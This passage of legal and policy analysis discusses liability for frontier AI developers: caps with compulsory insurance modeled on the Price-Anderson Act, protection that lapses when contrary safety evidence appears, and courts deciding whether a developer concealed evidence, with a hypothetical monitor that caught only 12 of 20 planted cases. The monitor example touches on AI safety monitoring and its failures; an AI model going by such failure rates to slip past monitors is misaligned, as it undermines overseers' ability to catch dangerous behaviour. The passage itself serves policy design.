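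A cap with compulsory insurance makes payment more reliable but can set liability too low to encourage precautions. In this example, the repair would save the developer money only if the cap exceeded $25 million. Insurance also weakens the incentive unless the insurer charges more for riskier models, which is hard when nobody can measure the risk well. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system of this kind for American nuclear power. Each plant must carry private insurance, and after a large accident all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, and could do the same for frontier developers. But $16 billion would cover very little of the damage from a pandemic, so a cap shouldn't replace direct controls on the most dangerous models.

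Protection that lapses when contrary evidence appears gives developers the strongest incentive to act on that evidence, but also a reason not to look for it. A developer that never checks its monitor after release will not find the evidence that would end its protection. The law would therefore have to make continued testing a condition of protection. It should also make protection lapse when contrary evidence appears elsewhere, such as in a competitor's incident report, once the developer has had reasonable time to respond.

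The law must also settle who decides whether a developer concealed something. From 1996 Michigan protected makers of FDA-approved drugs from product liability suits unless they had deceived the agency. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that victims generally couldn't use this exception unless the federal government had found the deception, which left them dependent on an agency with many other priorities. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023. An AI law should let the court hearing the injury case decide, and if Congress creates a federal regulator, Congress should expressly give courts this power. The court could compare the safety case the developer filed with the test results and staff objections the developer had at the time. A developer that had left out the trial in which its monitor caught only 12 of 20 planted cases would lose its protection, even if the regulator had never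 found out.
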